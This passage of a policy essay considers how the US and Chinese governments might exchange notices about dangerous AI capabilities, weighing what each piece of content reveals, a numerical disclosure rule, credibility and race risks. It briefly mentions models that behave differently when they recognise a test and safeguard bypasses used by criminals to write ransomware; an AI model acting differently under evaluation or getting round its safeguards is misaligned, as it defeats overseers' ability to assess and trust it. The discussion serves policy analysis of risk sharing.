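| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Swiftly, with no number of hours |
| Content | Time, place and nature, then cause, size of release and protective measures | Cases, deaths, laboratory results and measures taken | Not stated |
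| Permitted use | Unrestricted, unless given in confidence | WHO passes on what others need, in confidence | Not stated |
| Follow-up | Updates and prompt answers to questions | Continued reports and answers to WHO's queries | Not stated |

A capability notice would need different choices for several of these. Two governments could copy WHO's method for the trigger, so they wouldn't have to agree on a definition of a dangerous capability. They might ask, for example, whether the harm could be serious, whether the result surprised the testers, whether criminals or terrorists could use the model across borders, and whether others are likely to have the same capability within a year. A model that breaks into the copy of the clinic's network would probably get at least three yeses. One that writes slightly better phishing emails than the last model might get two, so the governments would have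 to decide whether two was enough.

Choosing which US agency should send the warning is difficult. Under the June order, the NSA is the most likely to have tested a new model's hacking ability, but a Chinese official would have good reason to distrust a warning from the NSA. A civilian office could send it instead if the NSA shared its findings with that office. In China, CNCERT/CC is the obvious recipient for a cyber warning, even though it shares vulnerability data with an office of the security ministry.

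A 24-hour deadline doesn't make much sense for a capability that nobody outside the developer can use. The deadline would be better tied to an event that changes the danger, such as the developer giving outsiders access. If the model is stolen, the sender should have only hours to report. The deadline should also avoid a weakness in WHO's, which starts only when a state finishes its assessment, so a state that doesn't want to report can delay by assessing slowly.

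The sender can mark the notice "for defensive use only" but can't check whether the recipient complies, so it would do better to leave out any information whose misuse it couldn't accept. Follow-up matters more for a capability finding than for a radiation leak, because the finding becomes outdated. The sender might promise an update when a new elicitation method makes the model more dangerous, or when anyone can download a model with the same capability.

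### What each piece of content gives away

A notice could contain anything from one sentence to a full test report. The usual contents, roughly in order of how much they reveal, would be:

| Content | What a defender can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| That a dangerous capability exists | Test its own models for something similar | That the capability is achievable |
| Its domain and severity | Alert the right agencies | Where a competing laboratory should look |
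| Recommended mitigations | Start preparing | Hints about which attacks work |
| Test results | Judge how urgent the danger is | How good the sender's best models and tests are |
| Elicitation method | Reproduce the finding | A recipe, for anyone with a suitable model |

Which information is safest to share depends on the capability. Advice to install Linux patches within two days gives away almost nothing, and a government could send it without mentioning a model. Advice to screen DNA orders for a particular sequence might reveal which sequence is dangerous. Anthropic lost little by publishing its simple elicitation method for Mythos Preview, but for a model that helps with biological weapons, the method could be the most harmful part to disclose.

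A useful notice could end with the mitigations: "An unreleased model developed in our country can break into typical hospital networks without human help. We expect others to have similar models within a year. We suggest you disconnect old equipment and install patches faster." A Chinese health official could act on this notice. A Chinese laboratory would learn that the capability exists, but not how the model was built or what the testers typed.

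*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, covers a broader version of this problem. They examined whether cooperating on a topic could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: shared protocols, and mechanisms for verifying what an AI developer has or hasn't done.

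The two governments could agree on a blank form for capability notices, which would be a shared protocol, without revealing anything about their models. A completed form is riskier on each of the criteria, and the risk increases further down the table. The concern about opportunities for harm is also a reason to send notices as plain text. If the sender attached a program for reproducing the test, the recipient would have to worry about what else the program did.

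China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes similar suggestions from American experts at a Brookings Institution event in October. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, including what was already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges on how to test models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the data for such negotiations don't exist.

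Officials could practise with public information. Each side could fill in the form using the published findings on Mythos Preview, then compare severity ratings with the other, so that they discover any disagreement before an emergency.

### A rule for telling a rival

The rule for keeping or disclosing a software vulnerability turned on the chance that a rival would find it too. A capability notice depends more on whether the rival would do anything useful with it. As an illustration, which no government is known to use, a state should tell its rival when

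p × H > c + v

H is the harm to the sender that the recipient could avert, and p is the chance that the recipient acts. The damage to the sender from speeding up the rival is c, and v is the advantage the sender loses by telling. H leaves out harm to the recipient's own citizens, so the rule doesn't depend on goodwill.

Suppose a safeguard bypass works on both countries' models, and American developers have blocked it, so criminals use it on Chinese chatbots to write ransomware for attacks on American hospitals. The harm to the United States that a fix would prevent (H) is 20, and the Chinese developers are as likely as not to fix it (p = 0.5). The bypass teaches them little about building better models (c = 1), and American intelligence has only a modest use for it (v = 2). Then p × H is 10 and c + v is 3, so the United States should tell China about the bypass. This holds even if it thinks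 the chance of a fix is only 20%, since the break-even point is 15%.

Either of two changes would reverse the answer. If most of the criminals run their own downloaded copies of a Chinese model, Chinese developers can't do much about them, and H might fall to 4. Then p × H would be 2, which is less than 3. If instead American spies were using the same bypass to get documents out of the assistant in a Chinese ministry, and that raised v to 15, c + v would be 16 and the agency would want to keep quiet.

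Now take an elicitation method that gets a model to help with a biological weapon. An engineered disease could reach the sender's country wherever it started, so H is large. But most of what the recipient could do about it, such as screening DNA orders and restricting its own models, requires only a warning that the danger exists. The method itself would help a little more by letting the recipient test its models properly. Suppose that p is 0.3 throughout:

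| | p × H | c + v | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without the method | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 24 |
| Adding the method | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 20 + 1 = 21 | −18 |
| Warning and method together | 33 | 27 | 6 |

A government that applied the rule to the whole package would send it, because 33 is more than 27, but it would do much better to send only the warning. It therefore has to apply the rule to each piece of content separately, starting with the least revealing.

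The rule also leaves out leaks to third parties. If the method had a 1% chance of leaking from the recipient and doing 500 units of damage, the expected loss would be 5, more than the 3 gained by sending it. A leak would matter much less for a bypass that criminals already use.

All of these numbers are invented, and a real government would argue most about c. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that top Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. If that's right, a hint from Washington saves a Chinese laboratory less time than it used to. But benchmarks measure general ability, and one side could still be well ahead in a dangerous capability that few benchmarks cover.

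Bessent appears to put a high value on staying ahead. According to AsiaOne, he said after Shenzhen that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. An administration that thinks this way will set c and v high and send few capability notices. China might find it easier to send a notice about its own models, since the leading American laboratories would usually learn less from it, but the notice would reveal how far China had got.

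### Whether the recipient would believe it

A state could falsely report a capability to frighten its rival or make it waste money on defences. The recipient can't test a model it can't access, so it may be tempted to ignore every notice.

That would often be a mistake. Suppose a Chinese agency thinks there is a 5% chance that an American laboratory has a model that can attack hospitals. Preparing costs 1 and would save 10 if the model exists, so preparing is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 10%. The agency also thinks that Washington would send a notice 90% of the time if the capability were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. After receiving one, it should put the chance at

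(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

The notice has only about a 14% chance of being true, but the agency should still prepare. If Washington bluffed 60% of the time instead, that chance would be about 7%, and the agency should ignore the notice. A state that wants its warnings to work therefore has a reason not to bluff much, at least about dangers that are easy to prepare for. The argument is weaker when preparing requires a major sacrifice, because no government would stop its own AI research on a 14% chance that its rival was telling the truth.

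The sender can also offer evidence, such as vulnerabilities that the model found and vendors have since patched. It can send a hash of the full test report, as Anthropic did with its unpublished bugs, and release the report years later, when it's harmless. The hash wouldn't prove that the tests were honest, however. Biological findings would still be the hardest to support safely.

### Whether a warning would start a race

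A notice also risks prompting the recipient to develop the capability it describes. If the recipient's leaders learn that a model can break into hospital networks, they may order their own laboratories to build one. They might have done so eventually without the notice, but it could lead them to do so sooner.

Staying silent can give away the same fact. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. A rival might similarly infer that a dangerous capability exists if a laboratory suddenly stopped publishing its biology results or an agency rushed to patch every power station.

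The timing matters most. A notice sent a week before a public announcement speeds the rival up by a week, but it also gives hospitals and response teams a little time to prepare before criminals start exploring what the new model can do. A notice sent a year before anybody else knew could change the rival's research plans. The rival is likely to develop a hacking ability anyway if it comes from general progress in coding. A government should be much slower to mention a capability in an area that its rival hasn't thought of testing, particularly if the rival has a weapons programme that could use it.

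The exchanges planned under the September agreement come "without a commitment to slow AI development" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A state that reports a dangerous capability therefore can't count on the recipient to respond with caution.

### Where the notice goes next

China's 2021 vulnerability disclosure rule has made foreign companies wary because a report meant for defenders may reach an intelligence service. A capability notice carries the same risk. An office that received a list of weaknesses in hospital networks might pass it to people who attack those networks. Even if the office promised to limit how the list was used, the sender couldn't check whether it kept that promise.

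The sender can assume that the recipient's spies will read everything it sends. Microsoft did roughly that when it cut its early warnings to programme members that must report vulnerabilities to their governments. A notice containing only the domain, the severity and some advice would interest an intelligence service but give it nothing to use. The sender can report individual bugs to their vendors as usual and leave them out of the notice until patches exist. These precautions don't make it safe to share a method for eliciting a weapons capability from a model, because that method is dangerous in the hands of any state with a weapons programme.

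American developers already have reasons to hesitate before volunteering a finding to their own government, and the possibility that it could also go to Beijing would give their lawyers another reason to advise against it. The government could reassure companies by agreeing beforehand never to pass on certain parts of a finding. Test results and elicitation methods would be sensible parts to start with. Without such a promise, companies might tell Washington about fewer of the capabilities worth sharing with Beijing, even if the channel between the two governments worked.
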